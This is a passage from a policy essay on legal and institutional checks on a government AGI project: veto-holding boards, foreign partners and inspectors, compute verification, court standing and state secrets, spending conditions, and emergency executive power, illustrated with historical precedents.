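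Expiry dates make the locks somewhat stronger. If permission to run lasts a week, a director who shuts the holders out has at most a week to defeat the lock before the machines stop. This would work even in a data centre with no connection to outside networks, which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, because the chips would stop without a signal and staff could carry new signatures in by hand. The guards and the director should also answer to different officials, although a President who commands both could still order them to cooperate.

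### Deadlock, sabotage and lost time

A single veto can paralyse an institution. From 1652, one deputy in the parliament of Poland–Lithuania could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers learned to bribe deputies to do so. If an AGI project needed all five holders to consent to every step, a rival could block a step by bribing any one of them. A four-of-five rule prevents one holder from blocking a step, but in the example above it raises the risk of passing an unsafe step from 3% to 19%.

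The number of holders who must consent should depend on whether the project could undo a wrong approval. A team that is wrongly refused can return with better evidence, but nobody can recall released weights. Unanimity is therefore worth the risk of a wrongful refusal for releasing weights or giving a model control of weapons, while four of five holders should be enough for a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit her board to technical safety and leave strategy to others. Holders should have to give written reasons based on technical safety, which would make it harder to trade a vote for a favour.

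She takes seriously the danger that a spy or a disgruntled engineer would misuse the pause. One alternative is to let staff request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. She points out that review might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes, so the more cautious policy is to let staff pause the run immediately and require senior approval to extend the pause beyond an hour. Misuse would cause a fairly small delay. A saboteur who stopped a 100-day run for an hour every day would set it back by about four days, and somebody would surely notice the pattern first. Managers might also accuse an honest engineer of sabotage, so a record of each pause should go to the inspectorate in Congress.

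The delay from the checkpoints depends mostly on whether the holders work in parallel. If five holders each took a week, one after another, four checkpoints would add 140 days to a model's development. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 120 days, the tasks that a rival's AI could complete would become about 2.2 times as long in that period. If all five holders read the safety case during the same week, the checkpoints would add 28 days, and the rival's tasks would become about 1.2 times as long. Each holder should therefore have a fixed week to answer, and an alternate should vote if the holder does not.

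## Admitting foreign partners and inspectors

A drafter who wants a veto holder that the President cannot dismiss can give the veto to a foreign government or its inspectors. A foreign government pays and protects its own officials, and it can speak to the press without US permission. But the host country can refuse those officials entry or withdraw from the agreement that gave them their rights. Foreign veto holders also have their own interests. An inspector may be a spy, and a partner may block a safe step because it wants a better price for its chips.

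Foreign governments could take part as joint owners, who help pay for a shared project and vote on what it does, or as inspectors, who have no say in a national project but check that it keeps to agreed limits. Joint ownership gives them much more control, but the leading country has to share its most valuable secret. The host gives up less under inspection, so inspection is the more realistic arrangement between rivals.

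### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill's note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which he describes as work in progress, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The AGI project's nine founding members would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build its models.

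The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies, though companies could not vote. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

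MacAskill's list of major decisions includes releasing weights, deploying a model and choosing the values it is trained to follow, but not starting a training run. The members would adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, but unless that policy required a wider vote on each run, the United States could start a run alone.

The founders' condition also needs firmer drafting. The treaty text in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a second version of the same note, omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Suppose companies bought the entire 23%, and their shares were left out of the count because they carried no votes. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. With the founders' condition, it would still need the support of five partners.

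MacAskill adds physical protections in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might well reject the kill switches. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them, so that a single partner could shrink the project but not stop it.

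### Whether partners would insist on checks

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each partner will fear being overpowered by the others and demand checks before it joins. He also thinks that few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats, so the typical leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

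Intelsat's history gives this some support. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the satellite system alone but accepted limits on its control. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 percentage points from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it.

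An AGI treaty should not copy the 60-day rule, because a government that wanted to take a risky step could get easier terms by waiting. Sharing control of satellites was also easier for the United States than sharing control of an AGI project would be, because the armed forces had their own satellite systems, whereas an AGI project's main model could be the country's most important military technology.

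The partners' bargaining power will probably be greatest before the project has their chips and machinery. MacAskill suggests that they threaten to withhold the lithography machines used to make advanced chips, and that they form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. But his draft treaty is interim, and the final terms could come as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat's members also left the final terms for later, and in 1973 they capped the American vote at 40%. The AGI project's partners could hardly count on a similar concession once AI could do their engineers' work, so they should insist on receiving their kill switches and their parts of the weights at the start.

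MacAskill has become less sure since he first wrote the note that an international project is desirable. It might be slower and more bureaucratic than a national one, and more people would be able to leak its secrets.

### Selling shares to foreigners

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares. A single country, including a rival such as China, might own up to 20%. The host government could still forbid a product or halt development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

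Bostrom mainly argues that property law is older and better tested than any new treaty, and that rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would resist a seizure. A company could also begin at once, while a treaty might take years to negotiate. These are real advantages, and the plan would also avoid making one government both owner and regulator.

Foreign ownership is a weaker safeguard against a security claim. Bostrom points out that the US government can already cap foreign ownership of defence contractors and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Officials could try to apply the same rules as soon as an AI company's work became classified. The US Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Foreign shareholders might therefore receive a fair price but lose their influence over the project, which is what matters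 for oversight.

The most useful part of the plan is a lock that could also protect a joint project. Several countries would each regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding their messages. A host can defeat an ordinary kill switch by blocking its signal, but blocking these messages would stop the machines. If the host's engineers removed the lock, its partners would probably notice that the machines had kept running without their messages.

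### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

A partner in an AGI project would want the kind of right Britain once had over American use of the atomic bomb. On 19 August 1943, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which combined their countries' work on the bomb. Neither country could use it against anyone else without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would supervise the joint work. Nobody told Congress about the agreement. A Soviet spy apparently reported its details to Moscow about two weeks after the signing.

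Britain consented on 4 July 1945. The published minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) record that Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson said his government "concurred" in using the weapon against Japan, and that the committee took note. They record no debate. The Americans followed the procedure even in wartime and in complete secrecy. But Britain supported using the bomb, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused.

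The partnership broke down soon after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and his officials could not find the American copy. Somebody had filed it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking that "Tube Alloys", the project's British code name, referred to ship parts. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with its wartime allies. Most of the legislators who wrote the Act knew of neither agreement. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

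Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. Its members were furious that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons and pressed President Truman to end the veto. Britain gave it up on 7 January 1948 under a new arrangement that allowed only limited sharing of technical information. The British government still did not tell the public that it had lost the veto. Churchill asked Truman in 1951 for permission to publish the agreement, but Truman refused, and Churchill did not read it out in Parliament until 1954.

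A public treaty would make it much harder for Congress to cancel a partner's rights by accident, but Congress could still do so deliberately. When a new statute conflicts with an older treaty, American courts apply the statute, even though the country remains bound by the treaty under international law. Such a statute could override both MacAskill's voting rules and Bostrom's shareholder protections. By 1946 the United States had its own bomb factories and no longer needed Britain's consent for anything practical. A partner in an AGI project should therefore keep something the project needs every day, such as one of the keys in Bostrom's lock.

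### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

A host can admit inspectors without sharing control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the strongest inspection rules that states have accepted. Any member that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors can arrive in the country 12 hours after the state receives notice, but the state may take another 108 hours to let them into the site.

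To protect unrelated secrets, the state can use managed access. It may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, switch off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present. Inspectors may have to choose a sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. An AGI treaty could use parts of this sensible compromise. But the system has been tested little in practice, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

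Congress also made an exception for the United States in the 1998 law that carries out the convention. The President may refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that it may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal could put the country in breach. But inspectors cannot force their way in, and an American official who kept them out would be following American law. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should accept stricter terms.

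The partners in an AGI treaty should read each other's implementing laws before the treaty takes effect. If one of those laws lets a leader refuse an inspection on security grounds, the other partners should be free to delay their obligations until that country's legislature removes the exception.

### How nuclear inspections end

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly diverting material to weapons. Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency's inspectors more information and wider access. The American version, in force since 2009, excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and to places and information associated with them, and the United States decides what the exclusion covers. The exclusion is defensible for a country that the Non-Proliferation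 Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, because the inspections were never meant to uncover its arsenal. In an AGI treaty, the same wording would exclude the entire project from inspection.

A host can also end inspections without leaving the treaty. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. On 2 July Iran's president put into force a law that suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency and required the Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. The inspectors left within days. Some returned in August, and a deal in September was supposed to restore wider access, but Iran declared it void in November. By then inspectors had visited several undamaged sites but none of the three that the United States had bombed. Iran remained a member of the Non-Proliferation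 Treaty throughout. Its fear of further attacks was genuine, but its refusal also left inspectors unable to check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped because of a temporary emergency and never resumed. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, but both paused them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and the following February it suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection. The pause was reasonable, but it had no end date, so inspections could resume only if both governments agreed. An AGI treaty should set a date on which inspections restart automatically.

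A state can also leave openly. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but it judges for itself whether they justify leaving. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that only one day of the notice period remained. By then it had expelled the inspectors, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

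American presidents have used similar withdrawal clauses without a vote in Congress. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. A three-month notice period would be almost long enough for a 100-day AI training run. The treaty should keep inspectors in place during the notice period, prohibit new training runs until it ends, and restart the full period if a state suspends its notice and later revives it.

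### What an AI inspector could check

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no comparable physical trace to distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. They could still measure the site's computing capacity.

MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100, one of the chips it mentions, can perform very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run at the limit would take about 290,000 chips working for 100 days. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the site would draw about 400 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records would probably reveal a site that large, and inspectors could then count the chips and compare the total with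 sales records.

These checks would be less reliable if a state split the run among many smaller sites. Newer chips would need less space and power for the same work, and better algorithms could produce a more dangerous model without reaching the limit. Power meters cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that researchers cannot reliably use the computing power spent on training to predict what a model will be able to do. A site could therefore pass all these checks while containing a model that alarmed its own engineers.

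Inspectors could learn some things from training records that they cannot learn from counting, but the host might forge the records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check that the results matched the snapshots. This would make records much harder to forge. But it requires trustworthy chips, a complete list of where they are, and a way for inspectors to rerun the training without learning how to build the model.

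Chips with built-in enforcement will take longer to develop. Hastings-Woodhouse describes designs that would stop chips from running without a licence, or prevent their owner from connecting too many of them. She cites a RAND report that found these designs possible in principle but perhaps several years from use. She also cites a proposal for a more flexible device, with convincing prototypes expected after about 18 months of concentrated work. A treaty signed now would have to rely mainly on counting chips, metering power and inspecting records.

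The chemical inspection rules would also need major changes. They let the host switch off computers, which does little harm when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but in a data centre the inspectors have come to examine the computers. Up to five days can pass between notice and entry, which is long enough to erase records, though removing hundreds of thousands of chips in that time would be hard to hide. The host should send inspectors digital fingerprints of its records throughout each run, so that they could detect later changes without reading the records in advance.

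Hastings-Woodhouse suggests starting this research in one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, separately from the AGI project. The researchers would need less restrictive clearances and could work with foreigners. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent for rivals developing verification tools before they agree on limits. American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions while their governments were still competing.

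### Where the ruling party controls every domestic check

In China the Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the armed forces, so a Chinese version of an independent inspectorate or panel of judges would ultimately answer to the same leaders as the project. Foreign inspectors might be the only people with a right to enter who did not answer to those leaders.

Foreign inspectors could count chips, measure electricity use and tell other governments what they had found or that they had been turned away. They could not stop a training run unless the treaty also gave them something like Bostrom's keys, and a government that refused to share power at home would be unlikely to give foreigners that much control. Chip counts also would not show whether leaders were using a permitted model to spy on their own citizens.

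Engineers might know about such abuses, but a right to interview them would not make them safe. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private. Many refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, probably because they feared what the government would suspect if there was no record. The inspectors could also offer to take scientists and their families abroad, but a government can prevent that by keeping the families at home.

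China would presumably demand the same access to American sites. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that if the United States pauses its project because of an imminent catastrophic risk, it should tell China and, ideally, provide evidence that China can verify. China would have more reason to believe the warning if it had its own inspectors in American data centres. But if the United States kept a right to refuse inspections on security grounds, China would almost certainly claim the same right, and each side would again have to rely on its own satellites and spies.

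## Making a breach enforceable through courts and budgets

If guards turn an inspector away, she can report the refusal but can't make them admit her. In the United States, a judge can order the project to let her in, or Congress can cut off the project's money. Both depend on executive officials to carry out their decisions, so whoever drafts the oversight rules should not rely on either alone.

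### Who can sue over a secret programme

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. Secrecy makes the injury hard to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act because they expected the NSA to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing, because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". They could hardly have shown it without seeing the list of targets. A citizen suing over an AGI project would have even less chance, because the harm she feared would fall on everyone and might never happen.

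Individual legislators rarely do better. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to hear a suit by six members of Congress who complained that a new law had weakened their votes, because the loss belonged to Congress as an institution. A whole chamber has a stronger claim. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the House had standing to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, the former White House counsel. But McGahn did not testify until June 2021, under a settlement, more than two years after the House Judiciary Committee issued the subpoena. A chamber controlled by the President's party would probably not sue at all.

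Congress can make standing easier to prove by giving named people a right to specific information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had not received information about political spending that a statute arguably entitled them to. An AGI statute should therefore give each member of the inspectorate a personal right to receive every certificate and enter every site, and to sue in their own name. It should also pay for the inspectorate's own lawyers, since the Justice Department would represent the project.

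### The state secrets privilege

A plaintiff with standing may still lose because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The privilege's modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court held that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The judge should examine the claim more closely if the plaintiff badly needs the evidence, but no amount of need can defeat a valid claim.

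The justices upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report. Decades later, one victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures but not the secret equipment. In 2005, a federal appeals court refused the families' request to reopen the case, partly because ordinary details about the bomber might have been sensitive at the time. They may have been, but a judge could have considered that question by reading the report in 1953, while the widows' case was still open.

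The Supreme Court's March 2022 ruling in *United States v. Zubaydah* shows how far the state secrets privilege extends. A Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish investigation into his treatment at a secret prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland. The Supreme Court still let the government refuse to confirm the location, because confirmation by insiders could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. The government could therefore refuse in court to confirm details of an AGI project that newspapers had already reported.

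*FBI v. Fazaga*, decided the next day, is more useful to a drafter. Three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets judges examine some surveillance evidence in private, and an appeals court held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, noting that the Act never mentions the privilege. It did not decide whether Congress could replace the privilege through explicit language.

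An AGI statute should explicitly bar the state secrets privilege in disputes between the project and its overseers, and send the secret evidence to the panel of judges instead. It should also specify what happens if the project refuses to produce the evidence. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets the government withhold a secret that the defence needs, but the judge may then dismiss the charge. Similarly, if the AGI project withheld the compute records for a disputed training run, the statute should require the judges to treat the run as unauthorized. A President might cite *Egan* to argue that the privilege is part of his constitutional power, which the courts have not settled.

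### How long a judgment takes

Courts have sometimes ruled against a President who claimed an emergency. In *Youngstown*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman's steel seizure, and he returned the mills at once. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which took seven times as long, the Court ruled, also 6–3, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let President Trump impose tariffs.

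| Step | Steel seizure, ordered 8 April 1952 | Emergency tariffs, first ordered 1 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses sue | Day 1 | Day 80 |
| A district judge rules against the President | Day 21 | Day 117 |
| The Supreme Court hears argument | Day 34 | Day 277 |
| The Supreme Court rules | Day 55 | Day 384 |

The tariff dates are from the case that two toy manufacturers filed on 22 April 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The wait was 324 days for the wider tariffs that Trump ordered on 2 April 2025. On 20 June, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to speed up the manufacturers' petition, according to its *Order List* (2025), and it took the case only in September. Importers kept paying because the lower courts suspended their own rulings or had them suspended during the appeals. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled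 every 120 days, it would grow about ninefold in 384 days.

The manufacturers had also sued in the wrong court. Only the Court of International Trade could hear their case, so the Supreme Court ordered it dismissed and decided the question in a parallel case that other businesses and twelve states had brought in the trade court. An AGI statute should name the court that hears each kind of dispute and set a deadline for its ruling. It should also keep a disputed step on hold until the court rules, so that the government gains nothing from delay.

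The tariff ruling gives overseers less help against a claimed emergency than the result suggests. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and they did not decide whether either emergency was real. Trump had also used an emergency over Cuba to threaten tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that he ended those tariffs after the ruling but kept the emergency.

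Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a President needs clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers, even under an emergency statute, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The government had also conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and it would be unlikely to make a similar concession about a military AGI project. A drafter should therefore state what the President may not do in an emergency, since a court can enforce a prohibition without deciding whether the emergency exists.

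A judge can hold an official who ignores a court order in contempt and impose fines or jail. But the marshals who would make the arrest work for the Justice Department, and the President can pardon criminal contempt. An order that also binds the project's contractors may work better, because a chip supplier or cloud company has shareholders and other customers to consider. Courts also risk retaliation. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, finds that institutions in several established democracies have tried, sometimes successfully, to limit the independence of courts whose rulings they disliked.

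### A clause that stops the money

A spending condition could work faster than a lawsuit, because the project could not lawfully pay its bills until it had the required document. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and Congress can attach conditions to appropriations. U.S. law already forbids any agency to spend money on a covert action unless the President has issued a finding.

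That rule covers money that Congress did not appropriate, for good reason. In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff kept the rebels supplied with Saudi donations and profits from the Iranian arms sales, and their defenders argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council. An AGI clause could avoid both gaps:

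> No money, equipment or service from any source may support a training run above the approved size unless the inspectorate has the board's consent and the latest certificate on file.

The consent has to come from the board in the executive branch, because a clause that made the money depend on a congressional committee's consent would probably be invalid under *Chadha*. Congress still writes such clauses, and agencies often obey them to protect next year's budget. The committee can receive the report instead of giving consent.

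Before a federal agency pays a bill, a certifying officer normally has to confirm that the payment is legal. An officer who certifies an illegal payment may have to repay it personally, and can ask the Comptroller General for a ruling beforehand. This check suits a secret project well because the officer only needs to see that the inspectorate's register shows a consent number and a current certificate, and doesn't need to know what the training run is for. But the check is weaker if the President insists on payment. The Justice Department, which would normally have to sue officers to recover the money, concluded in 1991 that the Comptroller General, as an agent of Congress, could not constitutionally release them from liability.

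Spending without a valid appropriation also violates the Antideficiency Act. A deliberate violation can be punished by up to two years in prison, but the government appears never to have convicted anyone under the Act.

### The Bergdahl exchange

In 2014 the Defense Department ignored a spending condition, claiming that there was no time to meet it. Congress had barred the department from using money to move a Guantánamo detainee unless it notified several committees 30 days in advance. When President Obama signed this requirement into law in December 2013, he objected in a signing statement that it could violate the separation of powers because the executive needed to be able to act swiftly. On 31 May 2014 the department sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar without giving the required notice, in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had held for almost five years.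 Officials said that Bergdahl's health was failing and that a delay or leak could endanger his life.

The GAO concluded on 21 August that the department had broken both the spending condition and the Antideficiency Act by spending at least $988,400 without authority. The department argued that the condition was unconstitutional in these circumstances. The GAO replied that it applies laws as Congress wrote them and leaves constitutional questions to the courts. Nobody was prosecuted, and the GAO reported its conclusion 82 days after the exchange, too late to reverse it.

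The officials may have been right about the danger to Bergdahl, but they could have told a few committee leaders in confidence before the exchange. The condition gave them no shorter procedure for an emergency. An AGI statute should provide one, such as a one-line notice within the hour for the reversible steps it already allows in an emergency, and should allow no other exceptions.

Congress can learn from a signing statement which provisions of a law the President may disregard, though the statement does not cancel them. In 2007 the GAO checked 19 provisions of spending laws to which President George W. Bush had objected. Agencies had carried out ten as written and failed to carry out six, while the other three had not yet been triggered. The GAO could not tell whether the President's objections had caused the failures. Congress should treat an objection to an AGI spending condition as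 a reason to hold a hearing before it releases the first payment.

### When to withhold the money

A spending condition is most effective before the project has bought its chips. The 100-day run in the earlier example needed about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $8.7 billion. The electricity, about 960 million kilowatt-hours at six cents each, would cost $58 million. A President could find $58 million in another budget account much more easily than $8.7 billion. Congress should therefore release the construction money in stages, and check at each stage that the inspectors have their accounts, offices and logs.

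Smaller penalties are a more credible threat than cutting off all funding, since Congress would not want to leave the weights unguarded. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary of Defense's office until he gave Congress overdue reports and unedited videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. An AGI statute could similarly withhold senior officials' travel money and performance bonuses from the day a certificate is late.

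The overseers need funding that doesn't depend on an annual vote, because the President or a hostile committee could otherwise starve them of money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve without such a vote. Congress could similarly give the AGI inspectorate a standing appropriation, while the project has to ask for money every year. A later Congress could repeal the appropriation, but if it did nothing, the inspectors would still be paid.

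### Personal liability for a false certificate

The people who sign the project's certificate should face personal penalties if it is false. Federal law already punishes deliberate false statements to the government with up to five years in prison. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer model. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false one and up to twenty for doing so wilfully. An AGI certificate should also state that each signatory made reasonable enquiries, so that a director could not escape liability by avoiding learning about a run.

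Criminal penalties work only if a prosecutor brings the case and the President does not pardon the offender. After the Iran-Contra affair, an independent prosecutor charged several officials with lying to Congress or withholding information from it. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, including former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose trial was about to begin. The usual time limit for federal prosecutions is five years, so an administration can also protect its officials by not prosecuting them before the limit expires. A ten-year limit would let a later administration bring the case, but it would not undo a pardon. The President has broad immunity from prosecution for official acts under *Trump v. United States* (2024).

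Contractors are easier to hold liable. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. If each payment to an AGI contractor depended on an accurate certificate, a false one could cost the company billions. The Justice Department can still ask a court to dismiss the case, and might cite state secrets. The statute should let the inspectorate oppose dismissal before the cleared judges.

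The quickest penalty for officials is administrative. If the judges find that a signatory certified falsely, that person should lose the authority to sign for the project. The next certificate would then be incomplete, and the payments that depend on it would stop. This penalty requires no prosecutor, and a pardon would not change the finding that the certificate was false.

### Whether law restrains an executive in a crisis

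All these devices work only if law can restrain a President who believes the country is in danger. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that it hardly can, because crises move too fast for legislators and judges lack the information to second-guess the executive. They draw on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and later Nazi party member, who argued that the sovereign is whoever decides when normal rules stop applying. Posner and Vermeule think that elections, public opinion and the need to be believed still restrain Presidents.

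They also argue that the law contains "black holes", where no rule applies to the executive, and "grey holes", where the rule is too elastic to restrain anyone. "Timely fashion" would be a good example of a grey hole. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* replies that elastic rules help the courts, because judges can choose how strictly to apply them. That is true when somebody challenges a public regulation, but it helps little if a secret programme never reaches a judge.

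History gives some support both to the view that courts defer to emergency claims and to the view that law can constrain the executive in an emergency. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the Army's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A judge set aside Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers found that the government had withheld evidence contradicting the claim. On the other side, Huq's (2012) book review, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, opens with a White House meeting on 25 September 2008, during the financial crisis. The Treasury had asked Congress for $700 billion and for the power to make decisions that no court could review. Four days after the meeting, the House voted down a revised plan. The law that passed on 3 October allowed judicial review and created new overseers.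 Legislators had political power over the Treasury because, by law, only Congress could provide the money it needed.

A Lawfare review objects that Posner and Vermeule leave open whether political restraint would work as well if everyone stopped believing that law should restrain the executive. Secrecy would also weaken any political restraint on an AGI project. If the main restraint is political, the most important legal duties are duties to tell legislators and the public when something is wrong.

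### What the pandemic showed

The COVID-19 pandemic tested, on a large scale, the claim that executives escape control in an emergency. In *The Bound Executive* (2020), Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries (106, according to Arnhart's 2020 *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic*). They recorded the legal basis for each government's response, whether courts or the legislature reviewed it, and whether local governments resisted. Of the countries whose constitutions provided for a state of emergency, only 43% declared one. A June 2020 draft of the study found that 58% of the countries surveyed by then had relied on legislation. In at least ten countries, all authoritarian, the executive acted without a clear legal basis.

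During the COVID-19 pandemic, courts reviewed the substance of government decisions as well as the procedure. In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg describe judges who weighed restrictions against public health, ordered governments to do more against the virus, and supervised decisions to postpone elections. Kosovo's Constitutional Court required legislative approval for a lockdown that restricted rights, and Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government needed legislation to keep tracking infected people through their phones.

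These findings count against the claim that every emergency frees the executive from checks, but they do not show that the checks were strong everywhere. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* finds executive overreach in many states, sometimes despite legal safeguards, and cites an unconstitutional declaration of emergency in the Czech Republic. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* (Doan, Elshobake and colleagues, 2025) objects to counting local governments as restraints, since they hold executive power too. Local officials in Vietnam reportedly locked people inside their homes, and some told a man he could not go out for bread because bread was not food. A survey that records only whether a check occurred also cannot show how much it changed the government's policy.

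A pandemic is a poor proxy for a secret AGI project, for reasons that Ginsburg and Versteeg give. They argue that the executive is less constrained in a national security crisis than in a pandemic, when hospitals and towns hold much of the information, events move fairly slowly, and the national government needs local officials to carry out its decisions. An AGI project would keep its information in one compartment, might move quickly, and would not need local officials. People also knew when they were under lockdown and so could sue, whereas those affected by a secret project might not know it exists.

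The Israeli case comes closest, because the tracking used a security service's secret tools. But the government had announced that it would track infected people. Israeli journalists revealed that the service had secretly been collecting phone data for years, and the court had never had to rule on that collection while it was secret.

The study is therefore better evidence for how to design oversight than for how a President would behave. The checks worked where people outside the national executive had the facts and the government needed their help. Neither would be true of an AGI project unless Congress arranged it before the crisis, by requiring the project to send its logs to the inspectorate and by giving other institutions control of the keys and the money.

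## Testing a full design against a declared emergency

A President who wanted to escape oversight would probably invoke secrecy and urgency against every safeguard at once. One way to test whether a design would survive this is to write it down and attack it. The statute below is an illustration, not anyone's proposal. Some of its deadlines are deliberately loose, to show the problems that loose deadlines cause.

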